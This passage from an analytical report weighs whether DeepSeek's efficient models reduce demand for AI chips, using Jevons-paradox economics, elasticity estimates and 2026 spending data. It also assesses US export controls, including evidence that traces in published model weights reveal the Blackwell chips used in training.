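To estimate how V3's training cost affects Nvidia's profits, an investor also has to judge whether the reported cost is right, whether other companies can match it, whether they will then buy fewer chips, and whether Nvidia can keep its prices up. The fall in the share price does not show which of these judgments changed. The Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025), an essay on the economics of the episode, adds that technology companies' high valuations reflected expectations of near-monopoly profits. More competition could therefore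 lower share prices even if people used more AI.

Investors had little new technical information on January 27. Almost everything they needed to judge V3's efficiency had been public for a month. Share prices on January 24 and January 27 cannot both have reflected the technical facts correctly, and there is no obvious reason to trust one day's prices more than the other's.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that was close to the frontier but not especially cheap. Taboga found that the S&P 500 fell 1.5 percent and the Nasdaq 100 about 3 percent around both this release and that of R1. But Nvidia lost only 4.6 percent around the Kimi K3 release, while the Chinese AI developers Zhipu and MiniMax lost 35 and 17 percent. Taboga infers that investors took R1 as news about how much compute AI needs, and Kimi K3 as news about how many companies could supply a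 good model.

This makes the fall fairly good evidence of what investors believed, but other events complicate the comparison. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 there was also a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga did not try to separate these influences and warns that the figures are not estimates of what the releases caused.

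The fall was unusual because investors have usually treated a better model as good news for the industry. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined 29 dates of major model releases and found that, on average, shares in the companies most exposed to AI did better than shares in the least exposed.

### The Jevons argument

Fortune (2025) reported that on the day of the fall, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicted that the use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient. In 1865 the British economist William Stanley Jevons observed that engines such as James Watt's produced more power from each ton of coal, yet Britain was burning more coal than before. Efficient engines had made coal worth using for many more purposes.

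Economists call this kind of response a rebound effect, meaning that people use a resource more when it becomes more efficient. They measure it as the share of the expected saving that the extra use cancels:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving / potential saving)

Suppose a better boiler could cut a family's gas use by 20 percent, but the family keeps the house a little warmer and saves only 15 percent. The rebound is 25 percent, because the family loses a quarter of the possible saving. In the Jevons paradox, the rebound exceeds 100 percent, so total use goes up.

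Cheaper AI models could raise total computing use if people found more tasks for them or used more computing on each task. Understanding AI stressed the second possibility, because reasoning models such as o1 and R1 give better answers when they generate more tokens. As tokens get cheaper, it makes sense to buy more of them per answer.

Nadella's company sells computing power, so he had a strong interest in this conclusion. Epoch AI agreed with the conclusion but thought the argument was poor. In most studies of modern energy markets, the rebound in use is too weak to raise total consumption. Even if it were strong in those markets, no economic law requires AI to follow the same pattern as coal. Epoch AI notes that more efficient use of water has often increased total consumption, while more efficient cars have mostly saved their owners money.

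The energy research supports Epoch AI on the size of the rebound. CCCEP (2015), a British center for research on climate economics, summarized estimates for households and gave a best guess of 10 to 30 percent for both driving and heating, although individual estimates ranged from 1 to 87 percent. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, a review for economists and policymakers, also found little support for rebounds above 100 percent. Researchers disagree somewhat about whole economies. *Energy Efficiency and Economy-wide Rebound Effects* explores the possibility that economy-wide rebounds are larger than commonly assumed, which might explain why energy use has grown so closely with GDP.

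Another reason these household estimates may be a poor guide to AI is that they measure how much more people drive or heat their homes. CCCEP cautions that they miss long-term changes in how people use energy. Jevons was writing about such changes, when people were still inventing uses for steam power. AI in 2025 was arguably more like coal in 1865 than like home heating today, but that is a guess about future uses, which the analogy cannot confirm.

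### When efficiency raises the demand for compute

The outcome depends on how strongly buyers respond to price, which economists measure as the price elasticity of demand, e. If e is 0.5, a 1 percent price cut raises the quantity bought by about 0.5 percent.

Suppose that developers learn to provide the same AI service with g times less compute, and that they lower the price g-fold as well. With a constant elasticity, people buy gᵉ times as much of the service. Each unit of it needs only 1/g as much compute, so the total demand for compute changes by:

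gᵉ × (1/g) = gᵉ⁻¹

If e is above 1, better efficiency raises the demand for compute. If e is below 1, it lowers it. The table shows the results of a tenfold gain in efficiency (g = 10):

| Elasticity e | Use of AI services | Demand for compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 times as much | 0.2 times as much |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 0.32 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 3.2 times as much |

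With an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold gain in efficiency triples the use of AI but cuts the demand for chips by more than two-thirds. Investors who sold Nvidia could therefore have been right about chips even if AI became far more popular. With an elasticity of 1.5, the same gain triples the demand for chips. For small gains in efficiency, the rebound is about equal to the elasticity, so the usual household rebounds of 10 to 30 percent correspond to elasticities of 0.1 to 0.3. If AI behaved like home heating, a tenfold gain would cut the demand for compute by at least 80 percent.

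Epoch AI states the condition a little differently, in terms of how well AI substitutes for other things people spend money on, above all human labor. If the elasticity of substitution between AI and everything else is above 1, cheaper AI takes a larger share of total spending. In a simple model with two goods, this elasticity is above 1 exactly when e is.

The elasticity can also change over time, as the history of computers suggests. The cost of a calculation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 percent of US GDP in 2000, so for four decades cheaper computing seems to have led people to spend more on it. After the dot-com crash, the share declined even though computing kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI thinks this happened because most people who wanted a computer or a phone already had one, and a second phone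 is of little use. It also thinks AI could avoid this limit by learning to do most human work. In the United States, wages and other pay are about 60 percent of GDP, roughly 100 times the share that goes to computing hardware.

The formula does not account for developers keeping part of an efficiency gain as profit or using it to make their models faster. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced such gains in July. The company cut the price of its cheapest model, Luna, by 80 percent and that of its mid-range model, Terra, by 20 percent, but gave customers of its top model, Sol, more speed instead. The formula also covers only the sale of a service of fixed quality, so it leaves out training, where efficient methods can make a larger run more worthwhile because of the performance effect.

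### Estimates of the elasticity

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, December 2025) estimated the elasticity from sales of AI models to businesses, using data from Microsoft's cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes software developers' requests on to hundreds of models. Several companies often sell access to the same open model at different prices. The paper's most credible estimate compares these sellers from day to day and puts the elasticity just above 1.

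This is the elasticity for one seller of one model. When a seller cuts its price, some of its new customers come from other sellers and add nothing to total purchases. The elasticity for the whole market must therefore be lower, and Demirer and colleagues conclude that a Jevons effect is unlikely in the short run. Two of the four researchers work at Microsoft, whose chief executive had predicted the opposite. Their estimate is preliminary, since sellers may change prices in response to demand, and it is of little use for predicting the long run, when customers can build new products around cheap AI.

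OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reaches a more optimistic conclusion from a large discount in the summer of 2026, when the prices of Luna and Terra fell by 90 and 60 percent for most of a 19-day period. Daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold and that of Terra 5.6-fold, while use of Sol, which had no discount, rose only 1.1-fold. The implied elasticities are about 1.1 for Luna and 1.9 for Terra.

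The discount is better evidence than most because its timing was clear and Sol provides a comparison. But it has the same weakness as the comparison of sellers, because customers could switch to Luna and Terra from other models. OpenRouter found that about three-quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from other companies. Part of the discount was also available only through OpenRouter, so some customers may have stopped buying the same models directly from OpenAI. Luna and Terra were less than three weeks old when the discount began, so their use might have grown without it.

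Neither study shows that the elasticity for the whole market is above 1. Demirer and colleagues also found that customers used the savings from falling prices to move to better models, which the formula does not capture. The price of a model as good as GPT-4 had fallen about a thousandfold in two years, yet the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant during 2025.

### Spending since 2025

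The four largest American chip buyers have greatly increased their spending since the stock market fall. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026 (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). Fitzgerald's growth rates imply about $114 billion in the same quarter of 2025 and an average of about $62 billion per quarter in 2024. These figures include buildings and, at Amazon, warehouses, but most of the growth is for AI.

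The companies also raised their plans during 2026:

| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | As of October | Increase (between midpoints) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | up to 21% |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | 12% |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | 11% |
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | 10% |

In July, Microsoft planned to spend $175 billion. It cut that figure slightly in October but attributed the cut to late deliveries by its suppliers, which does not suggest weaker demand. The four plans total between $720 billion and $740 billion. In January 2026, a year after the fall, analysts had expected only about $475 billion, according to Insurance Journal.

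Nvidia's revenue grew at a similar rate, from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, according to Taboga. Weekly use on OpenRouter rose from 0.53 trillion to 58 trillion tokens in the 18 months after R1's release. This more than hundredfold increase overstates the market's growth, because OpenRouter was a young company gaining customers.

The assumption that demand for AI chips will keep growing had therefore held up as of October 2026, contrary to the fears of January 2025. Taboga calls the growth "Jevons paradox in practice", which is a stronger claim than these figures can support.

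### DeepSeek's own spending

DeepSeek has also become a much larger buyer of compute. According to Zhang's article *DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, it spent about 1.2 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in 2025 and about 11 billion yuan (about $1.6 billion) from January to July 2026. The money went to renting servers and buying chips and other equipment. Its monthly spending rose about 16-fold. The 2026 total is roughly what Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis thought all of DeepSeek's servers had cost by January 2025. The four large American companies together spent about 250 times as much per month as DeepSeek in 2026.

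The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* first reported that DeepSeek's revenue over the same seven months was about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million), roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025. The company thus spent about 23 times as much on infrastructure as it took in from customers. Its reported loss was only 715 million yuan, so most of the infrastructure spending cannot have been counted as an expense in those months. The money probably went to equipment that DeepSeek will write off over several years. All these figures come from unnamed people with knowledge of the company's finances, and DeepSeek has not confirmed them.

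In August 2026 DeepSeek raised the price of a million tokens of output from its main model, V4-Pro, from $0.87 to $1.98, or $3.96 at busy times of day. It was still much cheaper than Kimi K3, at $15, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, at $25. Even before the increase, DeepSeek earned a gross margin of 83 percent on sales to software developers, so its running costs were already far below its prices. The higher charge at busy times suggests that it was short of chips, although it may just have wanted more revenue.

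Whatever the motive, the price increase shows that prices do not always fall when costs do, as the elasticity formula assumes they will. By September, DeepSeek's revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, more than double the rate a few months earlier, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. But V4-Pro's prices had also more than doubled, so the higher revenue does not show that customers were using much more of the model.

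DeepSeek had taken no outside investment before 2026. In June of that year it raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion, according to *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026). It began a second round almost immediately, and *China’s AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that it increased the target twice. The round brought in about $15 billion, nearly double the original goal. The company may sell shares to the public early in 2027, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). The investors include Tencent, the battery maker CATL and two state-owned telephone companies, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

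DeepSeek's second funding round was mainly to pay for computing power, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026), which also mentions a large data center the company is building in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek, which investors once took as proof that AI needs few chips, was raising billions of dollars to get more of them. It evidently does not think that efficient methods have made large amounts of compute unnecessary. Its spending does not show how much of that compute is for training better models and how much is for serving more users.

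### Three explanations for the growth

Spending on AI chips could have grown because efficiency made AI cheaper, because better models attracted new demand, or because companies were building ahead of demand to beat their competitors. The spending data cannot show how much each of these contributed.

A small extension of the formula shows why. If D is the growth in demand that would have occurred at constant prices, compute grows by a factor of D × gᵉ⁻¹. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, the four companies' capital expenditure grew 1.84-fold, a rough measure of the growth in compute. Suppose efficiency improved threefold over that year, the older estimate of the usual rate. If only price changed (D = 1), the elasticity must have been about 1.56, and the Jevons argument is right. But an elasticity of 0.5 fits equally well if demand at constant prices would have grown 3.2-fold. In that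 case, chip purchases would have grown even faster without the efficiency gains.

There are good reasons to think that demand would have grown even if AI had not become cheaper. Models improved a great deal in these two years and took on longer tasks, and a model that works for hours on a piece of software uses far more tokens than one that answers a question. Demirer and colleagues found that the typical token sold on OpenRouter came from a much more capable model at the end of 2025 than at the start. Efficiency contributed to this improvement, because developers used some of their savings to train better models. The effect of cheaper AI is therefore hard to separate from that of better AI, even in principle.

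The companies may also have built more than their customers will pay for. Insurance Journal reported in January 2026 that investors worried about this and about circular deals in which AI companies finance each other's purchases. Investors especially doubted that OpenAI could pay for the more than $1 trillion of infrastructure it had promised to build. Each large company also has a reason to keep spending as long as its rivals do, whatever it expects to earn.

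The large companies' October 2026 results are evidence that the boom is not purely speculative. Miller (2026), in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*, reported strong growth in both companies' cloud businesses. However, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft have all invested in AI developers that are also large users of computing power, so part of the money they receive for computing may be money they invested. If investors stopped funding these developers, chip purchases could fall sharply even if models still needed as much compute as before.

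## Which chips DeepSeek had and whether export controls had failed

DeepSeek's recent spending shows that it wants more chips, but it doesn't show whether US export controls have kept it from getting them. In early 2025, people drew opposite conclusions about the controls from the same few facts. Much of the evidence that could settle the disagreement appeared only in 2026. That evidence suggests that DeepSeek trained V3 on chips it had bought legally, and that it began training its next generation of models on chips that Nvidia cannot legally ship to China without a license.

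### The readings of early 2025

Two days after Nvidia's shares fell, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress in AI. American engineers can usually get more chips, so they have little reason to use them carefully, but DeepSeek's engineers had to. Once China can make advanced chips itself, it will have both the chips and the efficient methods. The controls also cost American companies sales. Brookings noted that its argument depends on DeepSeek's cost claims being accurate. It also pointed to older weaknesses of the controls, namely a black market in restricted chips and Chinese companies' ability to use chips in other countries remotely.

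Prominent defenders of the controls included Heim and Huang, Amodei, Gregory Allen in the CSIS report, and Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). They attributed DeepSeek's success largely to a badly drafted first rule, which let Nvidia keep selling China chips nearly as good as its best until October 2023. They also thought it was too early to judge the corrected rule, because companies keep using old chips for years. Their four opinions are not independent, since Heim co-wrote two of the pieces and Allen thanks him for comments on a third.

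Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He wrote that the controls were never meant to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. He argued that although $1 billion of trade can be hidden, hiding $100 billion is much harder.

The two sides were applying different tests. Brookings asked whether the controls had stopped a Chinese company from building an excellent model, and they plainly had not. Amodei asked whether they would stop China from building the largest clusters of the following years, which no one could determine from a model trained on 2,048 chips. His test is closer to assumption 2, that denying a rival chips slows it down. It also conveniently postponed any verdict on a policy he had publicly supported.

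### How DeepSeek could buy H800s

According to CSIS's government sources, officials thought the October 2022 rule would leave Chinese customers with the V100, a chip from 2017. The rule set limits on processing power and interconnect speed, and officials assumed Nvidia would take several years to design a new chip that stayed under one of them. They did not know that Nvidia builds tiny electrical fuses into its chips, which it can blow after manufacture to switch off defective parts. Nvidia blew fuses on finished A100s to slow their links and sold the result in China as the A800. The H800 needed some re-engineering, but this did not take years.

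RAND writes that the Commerce Department understood the mistake within a month, and former officials told CSIS that it was clear inside the government by December 2022. The department still didn't change the rule until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year ending that month, although this includes some chips that few people use for AI. CSIS cites reporting by The Information that there was almost no demand for smuggled chips while the A800 and H800 were on sale, because they were so close to the originals.

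There is good evidence that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. The company's own statement is weaker evidence than V3's engineering, because the H100 was never legal to sell in China and a company that used H100s would have had a reason to hide it. CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who observed that many of V3's methods are ideal for chips with slow links. DeepSeek set aside part of every chip to manage traffic, which it would have had no reason to do if faster links made this unnecessary.

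Nvidia's records also suggest that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, described documents from 2024 that his committee had obtained from the company. The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by Chinas military*, a Reuters report, quotes one that lists V3's full training as "2.788M H800 GPU hours". The same figure appears in DeepSeek's technical report, so Nvidia may have copied it. But the records also describe Nvidia's staff helping DeepSeek fit its algorithms and software to the H800, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026), and Nvidia would have known which chips its own engineers were working on.

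None of this shows what else DeepSeek owned. The company may have used H800s for V3 and kept H100s for other work, as SemiAnalysis believed. Nvidia said in early 2025 that DeepSeek's advances were "fully export control compliant", but it had strong legal and commercial reasons to think so. Amodei points out that any H100s DeepSeek had must have been smuggled. The House committee later wrote that DeepSeek "runs on advanced NVIDIA chips restricted from export to China". That sounds like an accusation of smuggling, but it would also be true of H800s DeepSeek bought before the ban.

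An earlier correction would have made V3 harder to train. RAND argues that DeepSeek would then have had to use H20s, which calculate 6.7 times more slowly than H100s. At that ratio, the 54-day run would have taken about a year on 2,048 H20s, and finishing it in 54 days would have required about 13,700. The real slowdown would probably have been smaller, because traffic between chips had kept V3's H800s far below their maximum speed and the H20 has faster links. If SemiAnalysis was right that DeepSeek had or had ordered tens of thousands of H20s, it could still have trained a model like V3, at a higher cost. This supports Heim and Huang's view that controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run.

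### Whether scarcity caused the innovation

DeepSeek's papers give Brookings some support. The company's engineers had to work around slow links between chips, and the links within each server were slow because of the American rules. With H100s, they would have had less reason to do this work.

But much of it only made up for the handicap. An engineer who finds a way around a slow link may end up no further ahead than a competitor with a fast one. V3's other big savings came from using few parameters per token and from 8-bit numbers, which are just as useful to a company with plenty of chips. CSIS adds that every leading developer was already pursuing efficiency before the controls, because it saves money or makes a better model possible. DeepSeek's owner, High-Flyer, had worked intensively on fast computing for its trading business before DeepSeek existed. American companies were also making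 small, cheap models, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Another problem for the scarcity argument is that researchers elsewhere had developed most of the innovations Barnett listed for V3. A shortage of chips might explain why DeepSeek adopted them, but not why they existed. Nvidia, which made the chips, also helped with some of the efficiency. In his letter, Moolenaar quotes Nvidia's records, in which the company credited "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". His account is selective, since he was arguing for stricter rules, but it does not suggest that DeepSeek had to innovate because it was cut off from American technology.

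If scarcity had greatly sped up Chinese research, V3 should also have been well ahead of the usual trend in algorithmic progress. It was far ahead of that trend compared with Llama 3.1 405B, but roughly on it compared with the leading American models.

Amodei denies that the controls were the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations. He says its engineers are very talented and did not have much less to work with than American developers. The second claim depends on the unconfirmed count of 50,000 Hopper chips, which he thought was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. If DeepSeek had only a few thousand H800s and its older A100s, it was much shorter of chips than he says, and it becomes more plausible that the shortage drove its innovations.

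Lin and Heim argue that scarcity also has drawbacks, because a company with fewer chips can try fewer ideas and finds it harder to test them at scale. This is more persuasive than RAND's further argument that if less compute produced better ideas, small startups would lead the field. A company with 10,000 chips may work more carefully than one with 200,000, but it doesn't follow that a company with ten chips would do better still.

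The controls probably influenced which problems DeepSeek's engineers worked on, but there is little evidence that they made the company more innovative overall. Even if they did, they helped DeepSeek only if the gain outweighed what it could have done with more chips. CSIS notes that the largest AI cluster of early 2025 had 200,000 H100s and belonged to the American company xAI. It thinks China might already have been ahead of the United States without the controls. That view is speculative, but Brookings' claim that the controls accelerated China's progress also depends on a guess about what would have happened without them.

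As for the harm to American companies, CSIS replies that Nvidia could not make enough chips for all its customers, so chips it did not sell in China went to other buyers, usually in the United States. Nvidia's later revenue is consistent with this. The more serious worry is that, in the long run, Chinese customers who cannot buy from Nvidia will give Huawei a market in which to improve. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the White House adviser David Sacks made this argument for selling to China.

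### Liang Wenfeng's remarks on chips

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, seemed to see chip scarcity as a hindrance. In a July 2024 interview, he said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", in the translation CSIS uses. This was half a year before DeepSeek became widely known, so he had no famous low-cost model to explain. The date also fits the idea that export controls take effect with a lag, because the H800 had been off the market for about nine months.

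CSIS presents Liang's estimate of a fourfold handicap in computing power as the penalty for using H800s in place of H100s. That cannot be right for the part he attributed to data, because the chip does not affect how much text a model has to learn from. It also conflicts with Heim and Huang, who write that the two chips perform similarly on DeepSeek's workloads. The gap in methods that Liang described makes a chip shortage more harmful, because a company that needs four times as much compute can do less with the chips it has. But the controls did not directly cause that gap, and judging by V3, DeepSeek had closed much of it by the end of 2024.

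More direct evidence of a shortage came when DeepSeek's app became popular in January 2025. The service broke down repeatedly, and the company temporarily stopped accepting new users. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks a lack of chips is the more likely cause. Even so, this is weak evidence about export controls. Almost any small company would struggle with that many new users in a week, and OpenAI, which had far more chips, also had to limit use of its GPT-4.5 model soon afterwards.

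DeepSeek's announcement of its V4 models in April 2026 is more useful. In a footnote translated in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, the company said that "constraints on high-end compute" limited how many requests the larger model, V4-Pro, could handle. It expected to cut the price substantially once Huawei delivered new chips in volume. Companies seldom volunteer that they are short of capacity, though this footnote also promoted Huawei. The admission supports Heim and Huang's expectation that controls would limit how many people a Chinese company could serve.

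The Chinese news site 36Kr, quoted by ChinaTalk, reported that DeepSeek was by then short of cash as well as computing power and had postponed image and video generation as a result.

### DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips

Good enough Chinese chips could make the American controls irrelevant. DeepSeek has tried them for training, apparently without much success so far. According to CSIS, DeepSeek judged early in 2025 that Huawei's Ascend 910C was unattractive for training, but found that each one delivered about 60 percent of an H100's performance when running a finished model. CSIS's industry sources said DeepSeek also thought Huawei's chips and software were years away from being a real alternative to Nvidia's.

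After R1's success, Chinese officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips. The company tried to train R1's successor, R2, on them but ran into persistent technical problems, according to three people who spoke to the Financial Times. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* reports that the team could not complete a successful training run even with Huawei's engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference (running the finished model), according to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025).

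36Kr later reported a "relatively serious" training failure in mid-2025 while DeepSeek was adapting its software to different chips. Its sources also said people inside the company disagreed about the direction of training, so Huawei's chips may not have caused all of the delay. Both accounts rest on anonymous sources, but they give the same date and cause, and DeepSeek's earlier doubts make them believable.

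DeepSeek's failed switch to Chinese chips is mixed evidence about American policy. The company lost months because those chips could not replace Nvidia's, as supporters of the controls would expect. But it tried to switch because the Chinese government urged it to. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Beijing also warned Chinese companies against buying the H20, which they could legally import. Beijing therefore caused some of China's chip shortage itself, although it might not have pushed domestic chips so hard without the American controls.

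Huawei's chips have since become more useful. In June 2026 a group including Huawei, but apparently not DeepSeek, reported completing the post-training of V4-Pro on a cluster of at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, cites a social media post by the Shenzhen government as the source. Post-training refines an existing model and can take far less compute than creating one, as it did for R1. The result shows that Ascend chips can update all the parameters of a very large model, but not that they could have trained it from scratch.

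Liang has told investors that using more domestic chips for training is a major priority. He expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the last quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. In December, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 was already handling substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash, one of its newer models, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

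Heim and Huang expected the export controls to limit deployment before they limited training. DeepSeek's experience partly contradicts this, because Huawei's chips are a better substitute for Nvidia's in deployment than in training. The number of chips may matter more than their quality for deployment. Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of one version of the Ascend 950 in 2026, which ChinaTalk estimates is equivalent to about a week of American chip production after adjusting for quality.

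### Allegations about Blackwell chips

Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips that followed Hopper, and the United States has never allowed its export to China. In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model with thousands of smuggled chips. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such smuggling and that the idea "seems far-fetched", according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026).

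Two months later, a senior Trump administration official repeated the charge in Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), saying that DeepSeek had trained its new model on Blackwells, probably at its data center in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond.

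An anonymous official who gives no evidence is a weak source, even if the government has good intelligence. Well-informed observers were still unsure which chips DeepSeek had after V4 came out in April 2026. ChinaTalk thought DeepSeek had trained V4 on Nvidia chips, but described the company as stuck with old Hoppers. It contrasted DeepSeek with other Chinese developers that it said relied on smuggled chips or foreign data centers.

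The evidence for large-scale smuggling is much stronger than the evidence for DeepSeek's part in it. In 2024, journalists at The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million, according to CSIS. Singapore later arrested three people over suspected smuggling. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the American rules, had fewer than 600 employees in early 2025 to cover all exports with possible military uses. By December 3, 2026, Nvidia's position had also changed. Huang told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

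### Hardware traces in the published weights

The first public technical evidence about DeepSeek's chips appeared on November 12, 2026, in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, from Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue. DePue examined the parameters, or weights, of models that Chinese companies had published for signs of the chips used to train them.

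The method depends on how a developer starts a model. Before training, every weight needs a random starting value. A program generates these values from a single number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. To save time, a chip divides the work among many parallel threads, each of which produces its own sequence. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, explains that the threads fill the positions in turn, so the number of threads determines where each value ends up. In simplified form, for the weight at position i on a chip that uses T threads:

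thread = remainder of i / T

place in that thread's sequence = whole part of i / T

A large initialization uses 2,048 threads for each of the chip's processing units, which gives a different T for each type of chip:

| Chip | Processing units | Threads (T) |
|---|---|---|
| H100, H800 and H200 (Hopper) | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200 and GB300 (Blackwell) | 152 | 311,296 |

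On an H800, for example, position 300,000 (counting positions and threads from zero) is past T, so the threads have already started a second round and thread 29,664 supplies its second number. On a B200, the first round is still going on and thread 300,000 supplies its first number. The same seed therefore gives a model different values at that position on the two chips.

Training then changes most of the weights, some more than others. The weights for words that never appear in the training data stay almost exactly as they were, and many others remain faintly related to their starting values. The researchers tried different seeds and thread counts, picked the combination that best matched these traces, and checked it on weights they had left out of the search.

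A search this large will find some good matches by chance. The best of N random results is typically about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average. For the roughly six trillion combinations in the search, that is 7.7, and Unemployment Labs uses 8. The strongest match for each of the six models it links to Blackwell was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above the average, so chance is not a plausible explanation for these results.

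V3 matched Hopper, and DeepSeek's two models from April 2026 matched Blackwell. V4-Flash matched the B200 or B300, and V4-Pro matched the GB200 or GB300. Recent models from Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group also matched Blackwell, while earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

The main alternative is the MI300X, a chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD that can be set to use 148 or 152 processing units. The United States restricts that chip too. To distinguish Nvidia's chips from AMD's, the researchers used small differences in how they carry out one calculation. Among 377 values in V4-Flash for which these differences matter, 363 matched Nvidia's chips and none matched AMD's. The researchers also reproduced V4-Flash's pattern on a real Blackwell chip. The AMD test was inconclusive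 for V4-Pro, but a company would have had to configure a whole AMD cluster in an odd way to produce the same pattern.

Unemployment Labs says the traces support the conclusion that DeepSeek also trained on Blackwells but do not prove it. They identify the chip that created the starting weights, and a developer could then train the model on a different machine. The 24 correct results suggest that switching machines is unusual, since developers normally disclose the hardware they trained on. The traces also cannot show where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access to them, or whether anyone broke the law.

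DePue also estimated the number of chips by dividing each model's training compute by an assumed chip speed and run length. For V4-Pro, this gives a central estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, with a full range of 750 to 6,000. The same calculation gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek reported. At about $70,000 per chip, the central estimate implies that V4-Pro's cluster would cost $140 million to $175 million.

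### What the use of restricted chips shows

If DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwells, this is evidence that compute matters. A company famous for efficiency would have gone to some trouble to use the newest American chips, even though it had older ones and its government wanted it to use Huawei's. Saif Khan, a former White House official quoted by Reuters, similarly concludes that reliance on smuggled Blackwells shows a massive shortfall of Chinese-made chips.

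The same fact counts against the claim that the government enforces the controls effectively. How much depends on where the chips were:

| What DeepSeek may have done | Importance of compute | State of the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Blackwells smuggled into China | It thought the chips were worth a serious legal risk | Enforcement failed |
| Trained on Blackwells in another country | It thought the chips were worth the trouble of working abroad | The rules had a gap, and it may have broken none of them |
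| Started the models on Blackwells and trained them on other chips | Little evidence | It could get at least a few of the chips |

The unnamed official's account fits the first possibility, and the weight analysis fits all three. Remote access was a large gap in the controls. The investor Stephen Wu told China Money Network that the rules restricted "where a chip is shipped, not who uses it", so a customer in Shenzhen could log in to a data center in Malaysia. The Wall Street Journal, which Unemployment Labs cites, reported that one project in Malaysia was installing about 36,000 Blackwells for the Chinese company ByteDance to use. That is more than ten times the estimate for any Chinese training run in the weight analysis.

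The evidence that compute matters also has limits. DeepSeek's use of Blackwells shows that it found them useful, but doesn't prove that it needed them to build V4. Among the models DePue could read, the newest from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper. Another Chinese company, Meituan, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 entirely on specialized AI chips, and DePue found no trace of Nvidia hardware in its weights. Chinese developers could evidently train large models without Blackwells in 2026, though this doesn't show how good those models were.

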